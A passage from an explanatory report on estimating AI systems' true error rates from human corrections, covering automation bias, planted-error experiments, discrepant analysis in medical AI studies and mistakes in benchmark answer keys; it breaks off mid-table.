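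Planting errors saves the researcher from searching for rare natural ones, but somebody still has to confirm that the unaltered answers are right. Suppose the researcher skipped this step and treated them all as right. In the running example, 5% of these answers are wrong and the user corrects 6.8% of all of them, so f would appear to be 6.8% instead of 4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then estimate the AI's error rate as zero instead of 5%.

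### Test questions in crowdsourcing

Companies that pay large numbers of people to label data often check their work by mixing in "gold-standard" items, whose answers the company already knows, and scoring each worker on them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete to label medical images. One image in three is a gold-standard item. The app shows users the right answer after each of these items, ranks users by their scores on them and pays the top scorers up to $30 per contest.

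In one experiment, 290 users looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed a cancerous cell. Users also saw test items, which were meant to measure their error rates. The researchers varied whether users answered with a yes or no or with a probability, and whether 20% or 50% of the test items showed a cancerous cell. When 20% of the test items did, users missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% did, they missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, so the mix of test items changed the error rates being measured.

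People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only one image in ten showed one, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

Experiments with planted errors usually contain far more errors than a good AI would make, so they overstate both s and f if people checking AI answers behave like the DiagnosUs users. Suppose an operator measures an s of 70% and an f of 6% in an experiment, but the figures in daily use are 60% and 4%. If the recorded error rate is 6.8%, the operator would estimate a true rate of 1.3%, when it is actually 5%.

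*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted bugs into code and counted how many a second person caught. The reviewers were typical of the contractors used for ChatGPT and spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. They caught far fewer bugs than AI models did, partly because some lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

### Catches and false corrections

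An experiment must report both s and f to be useful for correcting a record. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true at some point in a program, such as that a list is in order. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall.

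If rejecting a correct assertion counts as a false correction, s is 49% and f is about 26%. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people would catch about 25 of the errors and make 247 false corrections, so the recorded error rate would be 27%. Real users would probably reject fewer answers, whether right or wrong, because nobody asks them to judge each one.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people on a less clear-cut task. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without the AI. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong,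 but not that its scores had been altered.

There were 26 valid planted errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's accurate scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Two points isn't much on this scale, since the experts' blind scores for the same quality of the same video typically varied by about one point.

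The experts usually kept their own scores. They revised 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was accurate. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised scores in the planted-error cases moved towards the false score and away from the reference standard, which would be about 11 of the 312 scores the experts gave in those cases. The experts had committed to a score before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to be misled by its errors.

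### Checking without finding

People can work hard at checking and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

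In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but running the supplied example again might not.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases they checked only in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.)

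The catch rate varied widely between people and between tasks. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another. They spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 6 minutes on those where they failed, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

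When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so an operator couldn't find the missed errors by asking users how sure they were.

### Automation bias

People may miss a defect because of inattention, lack of skill, or automation bias, which is the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion even when they would have judged correctly without it. To measure automation bias, researchers need to compare people who saw the suggestion with people who didn't.

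*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, made this comparison with the same radiologists:

| What the AI wrongly reported | Radiologists correct without AI | Radiologists correct after seeing the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% |
| An abnormality | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% |

The last column gives the catch rate s, with ranges because the researchers presented the AI's results in several ways. The radiologists were far better at catching the AI's missed abnormalities than its false alarms, so a single s for this AI would depend on which kind of error it made more often. If an update made the AI miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, s would fall even though the radiologists had not changed.

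In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was wrong in two cases. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both of those cases, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians were right in both. After wrong advice, radiologists were right about half the time and the other physicians 38% of the time.

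Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right in each case, a quarter would be wrong in both by luck, which is close to what happened. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how many wrong diagnoses the advice caused.

People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but they were no better at resisting it. Their opinion of an AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how well they catch its errors.

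#### Persuasive explanations

In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence, and others also saw a written explanation from a language model. The AI changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

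| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their decisions on average, because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, the explanations would improve decisions on average with any AI that was wrong less than about 42% of the time. But they would also lower s, making people's corrections less informative about the AI. A company could add explanations to improve decisions, then mistake the fall in corrections for an improvement in the AI's accuracy.

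Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin conditions from a photograph. Experienced physicians were much less likely to be misled by the explanations. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more often, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

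#### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether people stop trusting an AI once they see that it is wrong, using an invented disease and an invented drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

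The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment decisions made the AI look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared the groups' recovery rates without separating treated from untreated patients would conclude that the labels worked.

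That explanation doesn't cover the second experiment, in which 118 other physicians used a drug that did nothing. Among both the "highly sensitive" patients and the others, 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 68 and 47 out of 100, respectively.

Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that users will discover an AI's errors just by seeing what happens next.

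### Planted errors and natural ones

These experiments are useful to an operator only if people catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, observed how 917 students dealt with both. The students described a programming task in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. The software usually replaced working code with a version containing a small planted bug, and gave students code that didn't work unchanged.

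Students' next attempt succeeded 90% of the time when the first program they received had a planted bug, and 51% of the time when it had a natural one. Students who edited the code typically changed four characters to deal with a planted bug and 24 to deal with a natural one. Natural bugs often arose because the student had described the task badly, so the program's whole approach could be wrong.

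The students already knew that the code had failed its tests, so these figures measure repair, not detection. Pădurean and colleagues also warn against treating the gap as a difference in difficulty, because planted bugs appeared only after a student had described the task well enough to get a working program. But the study shows that a convenient way of planting errors can produce errors of a different kind from an AI's.

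The choice of errors can have a similar effect. Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that experts could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video, but natural errors sometimes require such knowledge. In one of the videos, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. A catch rate of 44% could therefore be too high for factual errors that require specialist knowledge.

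People may also check more carefully when they suspect a test. In the programming study, participants saw their results after three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have contributed to the increase, but a catch rate measured on people who expect traps probably won't apply to people at work.

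The extra care people take after seeing the agent's code fail may not last. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the pattern holds, users of an AI that is correct 19 times out of 20 would have plenty of time to become less careful between errors.

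An operator can reduce these problems by altering a few real answers in the ordinary product, at about the rate of natural errors, and copying the kinds of mistake the AI is known to make. The method is slow, because at one planted error per 100 answers, collecting 100 planted errors takes 10,000 answers. The operator also has to withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it, which rules out the method for a live medical system and makes it risky for many others.

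### A better record from the same AI

The catch rate s and the false-correction rate f can therefore vary even for the same person. They depend on skill, effort, the difficulty of the case, the kind of error, how persuasive the AI's answer is and whether the person saw that answer before judging. Any of these can change while the AI stays the same.

Suppose a company adds a fluent explanation to each of its AI's answers. The answers themselves don't change, so the true error rate e is still 5%, but the users' catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. For simplicity, let f stay at 4%:

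| Per 1,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 35 |
| Right answers "corrected" | 38 | 38 |
| Recorded error rate | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The record improves by more than a fifth, even though the number of uncaught errors rises by three-quarters. Correcting the record with the old values of s and f makes it more misleading, because the formula gives an error rate of 2.3% and the company would believe it had more than halved the AI's errors.

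More trusting users would probably make fewer false corrections too. If f fell to 2%, the recorded rate would be 3.4% and the formula would give −1.1%. Since an error rate can't be negative, the company could at least tell that its values for s and f were out of date.

The same thing can happen without any change to the product. If an AI coding tool became popular with beginners, and they caught errors as rarely as the beginners in the programming study, the average catch rate would fall and the tool would appear to improve.

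A new round of planted errors would reveal the change. With 100 planted errors each time, users would catch about 60 before the explanations were added and 30 afterwards, a difference far too large to be chance. An operator using the correction formula therefore needs to repeat the experiment whenever the AI, its presentation or its users change.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias requires the person to see the AI's answer before deciding, so one remedy is to ask for the person's answer first. For example, a clerk reading a smudged invoice would type in 1,370 before learning that the software had read 1,870. The clerk could then change the figure, but the operator would keep both the first and final entries. Comparing them would show how often the AI's answer changes people's minds, and in which direction.

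Xu and colleagues compared showing people the AI's suggestion before they made their own judgement with showing it afterwards. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Experienced physicians generally resisted the AI's errors, but Columbia DBMI reports that they deferred particularly strongly when they saw a written explanation before making their own judgement. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague's opinion after looking at the case themselves, whereas software often presents its advice at the start.

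Blind verdicts also suit the methods that infer error rates from agreement, because a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't copy it. But the person and the AI may still get the same cases wrong.

Blind judging removes the AI's influence from the record, but the operator still has to correct for people's own errors. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' study were right about 70% of the time without the AI. If they were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, their blind answers would contradict 70% of its errors and 30% of its correct verdicts. An AI with a true error rate of 5% would then have a recorded error rate of 32%.

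The main drawback of blind verdicts is the extra labour. The experts who tested EduPanel went through every video's scores twice, and a clerk who types in every total gains little from software that reads invoices. An operator can reduce the work by asking for blind verdicts on only a random sample. With 10,000 invoices, clerks might type in the totals for 500 without seeing the software's figures, and check its figures on the rest. If a second clerk also read those 500 blind, the operator would have three separate readings of each, one from the software and two from clerks.

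Having reviewers produce their own answer before seeing the AI's works for tasks with short answers, but writing a whole program to check an AI's program would take too much work. A reviewer could instead decide, before reading the code, which tests a correct program must pass, such as checking that a refund cancels a charge. This takes much less work, but it catches only the errors that the reviewer thinks to test for.

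## Expert review of cases where clinicians and AI disagree

Medicine has some of the best evidence on who was right when a person and an AI disagreed. A hospital can record both the software's finding and the doctor's decision, and a later biopsy, scan or diagnosis often settles the disputed cases. Where no such test exists, researchers can ask other experts to adjudicate.

### Urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai

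In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American online clinic, in June and July 2024. The visits concerned respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Before each visit, an AI system made by K Health asks the patient roughly 25 questions in a chat, reads the medical record and suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

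A visit counted as an agreement only if the physician's type of diagnosis, drugs, doses, laboratory tests and referrals all matched the AI's suggestions. All of them matched in 262 visits, and at least one differed in the other 199. If we treat the physician's decision as correct, the AI's recorded error rate r is 43.2%.

Four other physicians served as adjudicators. For each visit they reviewed, two of them independently read the transcript and rated both the AI's recommendation and the physician's decision. If their ratings were more than one step apart, a third adjudicator joined, and the three discussed the visit before giving their final ratings:

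| Rating | AI | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The adjudicators rated 22.9% of the AI's recommendations and 32.9% of the physicians' decisions as less than optimal. The AI's figure is about half of r. They rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and both the same in the rest. If only inadequate and potentially harmful advice counts as an error, the error rate was 13.9% for the AI and 20.7% for the physicians.

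A physician's departure from the AI's advice was weak evidence that the advice was bad. If ratings differed only in visits where the two disagreed, the AI got the higher rating in about 48% of the disagreements and the physician in about 26%. They got the same rating in the remaining 26%, which can easily happen when two plans differ only in a dose or a test.

Reviewers most often criticized the physicians for treating patients without ordering suitable tests, such as a urine culture for someone with repeated urinary infections. The physicians also prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. The AI's most common fault was sending people to an emergency department unnecessarily.

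Physicians did better when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, or when they could see something the patient had not described. In such cases, an AI would be scored lower even if its advice was sensible based on the chat.

#### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators knew which recommendation came from the AI because the AI's and the clinician's were in different formats. K Health paid for the study, and its employees carried out the adjudication. Eight of the 11 authors worked for the company. According to the paper, the other three, from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai, led the interpretation of the results and kept full control over it. Cedars-Sinai, however, is K Health's partner in the clinic.

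The rating scale may also have helped the AI. "Optimal" meant an appropriate diagnosis and treatment that followed clinical guidelines, and K Health had built rules from guidelines into the AI. The adjudicators read transcripts and did not watch the videos, so they couldn't see everything the physician had seen.

The adjudicators often disagreed with each other. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two adjudicators disagreed enough to need a third. The published kappa of 0.76 is less reassuring than it looks because it describes the final ratings, many of which the adjudicators gave only after discussing the visit. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the physician Arman Shahriar asks why experts differed so much over such simple complaints and whether the discussions tended to help the AI or the physicians, neither of which the study explains.

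Shahriar also points out that the AI gave no recommendation when its confidence was low. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, and the study left those visits out. The 22.9% error rate therefore covers only the recommendations the AI gave, on five groups of symptoms for which earlier work had found it accurate.

Nobody recorded whether the physicians had read the AI's suggestions, which appeared only if they scrolled down. A physician who differed from the AI may have rejected its advice or never seen it, so the study can't be used to estimate a catch rate s or a false-correction rate f. Some agreements could equally reflect automation bias.

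### How often the AI is right in a disagreement

Other studies give very different answers about who is right when a doctor and an AI disagree. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read every mammogram without AI, then read them all again with it after a month's break. The researchers knew who had cancer from biopsies or, for most of the women without cancer, from two years in which no cancer appeared.

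The AI was right in 174 of 319 disagreements with consultants (55%), 238 of 380 with senior trainees (63%) and 560 of 838 with junior trainees (67%).

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones brittle. At least five of the seven disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of those (88%). Most of the AI's mistakes were missed fractures.

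The result was even more one-sided in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026). The AI and the radiologists' reports disagreed about small growths in the lung in 546 of 650 scans, and the radiologist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original report in all but two.

When a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, how often the AI is right depends on how many cases only the doctor gets wrong and how many only the AI gets wrong. The Singapore AI's output on the 500 mammograms was the same throughout, but it did better against junior trainees than against consultants because the trainees missed more cancers.

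The maker of the AI in the fracture study had not trained it specifically on children with brittle bones, whose repeated breaks and repairs make their bones look unusual. The AI classified 75% of the examinations correctly, and its specificity was only 57%, compared with 85% in an earlier study of other children. Pauling and colleagues think the disease is the likely reason for the difference.

The selection of disagreements also favoured the radiologists, because five or more specialists who agree are more likely to be right than any one of them. The AI was wrong about whether a fracture was present in 60 of the 336 images, and the average radiologist in about 52. A single radiologist's disagreements with the AI would therefore probably have split much more evenly than 76 to 10. When the radiologists later saw the AI's output and changed their verdict to match it, the change was correct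 83% of the time.

The reference standards also differ. A biopsy result doesn't depend on how radiologists read images. In the fracture study, two other paediatric radiologists set the reference standard, using the children's histories and earlier X-rays. They had more information than the seven readers, but any habit of interpretation that radiologists share would count in the readers' favour.

#### The mix of cases

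Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, which makes the AI look better in disagreements than it would in ordinary screening. Here are the consultants' 319 disagreements with it:

| | AI right | Consultant right |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 157 | 66 |
| Women without cancer | 17 | 79 |

The AI was right in 70% of the disagreements about women with cancer, mostly because it flagged tumours that the consultants had missed. It was right in only 18% of those about women without cancer, where it had usually raised a false alarm.

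Suppose 1% of the women had cancer, and the AI and the consultants made each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. Out of 10,000 readings, there would be about 22 disagreements over women with cancer and 950 over women without it. The AI would be right in 19% of the disagreements instead of 55%. In practice, the consultants would probably miss a larger share of cancers if cancers were rare, which would raise the AI's percentage a little.

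The share of disagreements in which expert reviewers side with the AI is a poor guide to the AI's error rate e, because it varies with the doctors and patients involved and leaves out every case where the doctor and the AI agree.

### Correcting the human labels

Researchers often have to score an AI against human verdicts that nobody has checked. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, studied how much mistakes in those verdicts matter. They used 736,083 retinal photographs from a Chinese national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Trained graders had labelled each photograph by whether the disease was serious enough to refer the patient, and an AI judged the same photographs.

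The AI flagged 79.6% of the photographs that the graders had labeled as showing referable disease and cleared 91.6% of the others. In laboratory tests, the figures had been 92.5% and 98.5%.

The AI and the graders disagreed on 67,225 photographs. Ophthalmologists reviewed random samples of these without knowing what either side had said:

| Disagreement | Photographs | Reviewed | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
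| Grader saw referable disease, AI did not | 9,339 | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| AI saw referable disease, grader did not | 57,886 | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

The most common reason graders wrongly referred healthy eyes was severe short-sightedness, which changes how the retina looks. They missed cases most often because they overlooked scars from laser treatment.

Wang and colleagues applied these percentages to all the disagreements and estimated that 8,933 of the graders' labels were wrong, or 1.2% of the total. After they corrected for this, the AI's sensitivity rose from 79.6% to 92.1% and its specificity from 91.6% to 92.1%. (The abstract gives the new figures as 92.5% and 98.5%, which are the laboratory results.)

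Relatively few wrong labels could change the AI's sensitivity a lot because referable disease was uncommon. The graders had found it in only 45,740 photographs, and about 5,900 of those labels were probably wrong. Each wrong label had counted as a case that the AI missed. The AI's overall error rate changed much less, from 9.1% to 7.9%. The graders were still right in about 87% of the disagreements.

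Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, looked for the same problem on a smaller scale. Their AI checked 23,251 X-ray examinations from an emergency department in Taiwan and flagged fractures in 1,357 where the radiologist's report mentioned none. The researchers picked 11 of these that also had a CT scan, which shows fractures more reliably, and confirmed a fracture in seven.

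That proportion may not hold for the rest, because the researchers chose the 11 as illustrations, partly for their clinical interest, and doctors may be more likely to order a CT scan when they already suspect an injury. If it did hold, the share of the AI's alarms that were correct would rise from 24% to about 72%. Huang and colleagues left their main results unchanged, noting that altering the reference standard after a study has finished can introduce bias.

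### Discrepant analysis

Wang and colleagues reviewed only the photographs on which the AI and the graders disagreed, and assumed that the others were correctly labelled. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. It misses any mistake that the person and the AI both make, so the review can remove apparent errors from the AI's count but can't add any.

The Singapore mammograms show how large the effect can be, because biopsies and follow-up supplied the truth even where everyone agreed. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and wrongly flagged 23 of the 250 other women, for an error rate of 14.8%. (These two totals fit all three groups of radiologists, provided that the disagreements come from the readings with AI.) The four consultants made 2,000 readings between them:

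| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant agreed with the AI | 1,530 | 151 |
| Consultant disagreed with the AI | 174 | 145 |

Treating the consultants as always right gives the AI 319 errors, a recorded error rate of 16.0%. In discrepant analysis, an expert with perfect information would review those 319 readings and find that the AI was right in 174 of them. That leaves 145 errors, or 7.3%, half the true rate. In this case the recorded rate was already close to the true rate, and the review would have made the estimate much less accurate.

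The same table shows that the consultants, who could see the AI's output, corrected 49% of its errors, including 86% of its false alarms but only 32% of its missed cancers. The errors that discrepant analysis would leave out are therefore mostly missed cancers, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies against the method. In its worked example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about seven of those. The new test detects 86.3% of the patients who have the disease, but it appears to detect 90.9% when compared with the older test, and 97.8% after a perfect third test settles the nine disagreements.

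The FDA adds that even settling disagreements by coin toss would make the new test look better, because the procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. If the Cedars-Sinai adjudicators had tossed a coin for each of the 199 disputed visits and left the others alone, the AI's error rate would have fallen from 43.2% to about 21.6%. A lower error rate after a review of only the disagreements is therefore not evidence that the reviewers judged better than chance.

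*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows that reviewing only the disagreements always raises a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity. The corrected figures can still be closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones if the older test used for comparison made many mistakes, but telling whether they are requires checking some of the agreements. A review of disagreements alone can show only whether the clinicians or the AI were right more often.

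*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically don't recommend discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. The method is still used, for example in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026), a study in Wales of an AI that examines stomach tissue. The original diagnosis stood wherever the AI agreed with it, and pathologists reviewed the other cases knowing what the AI had found.

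#### What the agreements may hide

In the retinopathy study, the AI and the graders agreed that 632,457 photographs showed no referable disease. The programme had sent a second grader only a random 15% of the photographs that its first grader called negative. If 1% of the agreed negatives did show referable disease, the AI's sensitivity would be about 80%, and the improvement from 79.6% to 92.1% would disappear. The true share may be far below 1%, but the study has no data on it.

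Later diagnoses can reveal mistakes of this kind. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed patients at five groups of English hospitals after a chest X-ray. The AI and the radiologists' reports differed on 28,261 of 93,326 X-rays, and experts reviewed 26,505 of those. They found something that needed action in 4,994. (The abstract says 6,750, a figure that matches the total only if the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed are added.)

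By the end of the study, 558 patients had a diagnosis of lung cancer. Their X-rays had looked like this to the AI and the radiologists:

| | Radiologist: abnormal | Radiologist: normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI: abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| AI: normal | 22 | 33 |

The AI called the X-rays of 55 cancer patients normal, missing 10% of the cancers. A review of disagreements could have found only the 22 whose X-rays the radiologists had called abnormal, which would have suggested that the AI missed 4%. Both the AI and the radiologists missed the other 33, compared with the eight or nine expected if their mistakes had been independent. The median time to diagnosis was 177 days for those 33 patients and 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had called abnormal.

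Follow-up shows which patients had a tumour, but some of the 33 tumours may not have been visible on the X-ray, in which case neither the AI nor the radiologist misread it. An "abnormal" verdict could also refer to something other than the cancer, so the AI may have missed more tumours than the table shows.

### Sampling the agreements

The remedy is to review some of the agreements as well. Zeltzer and colleagues had adjudicators rate all 199 visits in which the AI and the physician differed, and a random 85 of the 262 in which they agreed. The final figures count each sampled agreement as 3.08 visits (262/85) and each disagreement as one. Reviewing a visit took about 20 minutes, so leaving out the other 177 agreements saved about 59 hours.

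Suppose the adjudicators had faulted the AI in 10 of the 85 sampled agreements. Those 10 would count as about 31 visits and add 6.7 percentage points to the AI's error rate. Discrepant analysis would have left them out. Counting each of them only once would give too much weight to disagreements, which made up 70% of the visits the adjudicators read but only 43% of all visits.

Looking for shared faults seems to have been worthwhile. The adjudicators rated both the AI and the physician as less than optimal in about 14% of all visits, which account for roughly three-fifths of the AI's less-than-optimal recommendations. A review of disagreements would also have found some of these visits, because the two gave different advice, but only the sample could reveal cases in which they gave the same poor advice.

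This design is the stratified audit described earlier, with agreement and disagreement as the two groups. Hawkins and colleagues worked out the margins of error for a similar design with four groups, which splits agreements by whether both tests are positive or both negative, and disagreements by which test is positive. In their invented example of 3,000 patients, giving an expensive perfect test to 200 patients from each group leads to an estimate of 95.6% for the new test's sensitivity. Discrepant analysis of the same data would give 98.6%. If patients were chosen without regard to group, about 1,450 perfect tests would be needed, instead of 800, for the same precision.

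Reviewing a random sample of cases helps only if the analyst weights each sampled case by the number of cases it represents. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) tested an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 scans. Radiologists who didn't know the AI's results reviewed all 93 scans it had flagged and a random 107 of the other 4,949. This design is sound, and each of the 107 should represent about 46 scans. But the calculation of the AI's accuracy on the full set treated every unflagged scan outside the sample as free of clots, so a missed clot among the 107 would count as one error instead of about 46.

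Such a heavy weight makes an estimate of missed cases imprecise, as in Cronin and Vickers's example of rare cancers behind normal scans. But a modest sample can still rule out a very large number of missed cases. Wang and colleagues had ophthalmologists review 3,590 disputed photographs. If the ophthalmologists had also reviewed 1,000 random photographs that the AI and the graders both called negative, and found no referable disease, the true share of such photographs with disease would be unlikely to exceed 0.3%. The AI's sensitivity would then be at least about 88%, and most of the improvement from 79.6% would remain.

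Reviewing a sample of cases can't reveal a mistake that the adjudicators also make. If a guideline recommends the wrong antibiotic, an AI with rules based on that guideline may suggest it, the physician may prescribe it, and the adjudicators may rate both decisions as optimal. Only the patient's later progress could reveal the error, and the Cedars-Sinai study had no follow-up.

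## Errors in the answer keys of AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI systems. Its answer key is a human correction made in advance, because evaluators count any answer that differs from the key as the AI's error. A mistake in the key counts against every model that gets the question right, while a doctor's mistaken correction affects one case.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, assembled 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the answer key gives −√2. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that the written solution had correct algebra but an error in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, and was marked wrong.

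### What a few wrong answers do to a score

Suppose that 3% of a key's answers are wrong, and that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. In a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the key is right on 9,700 and wrong on 300. A model with a true error rate of 1% makes 97 errors on the questions where the key is right and three where it is wrong. The evaluator counts the 97 errors and all 300 questions with a wrong key, so the recorded error rate is about 4.0%. For a model with a true error rate of 2%, the evaluator counts 194 + 300 = 494 errors, or 4.9%. The second model makes twice as many errors as the first, but its recorded error rate is only about a quarter higher.

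If k is the share of wrong answers in the key, then

r = k + (1 − k)·e

This is the earlier formula for the recorded error rate, with a catch rate s of 100% and a false-correction rate f equal to k. An evaluator who knows k can solve for the true error rate e, but a small mistake in k affects the result as much as a small mistake in f did. If the recorded rate is 4%, the true rate is about 2% when k is 2%, about 1% when k is 3%, and zero when k is 4%.

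Models can also repeat the key's mistakes and get credit for them. Let model A be the one with a true error rate of 1%. Model B is wrong on 2% of the questions with a correct key, and gives the key's own wrong answer on half of the other 300:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the key is right (9,700 questions) | 97 | 194 |
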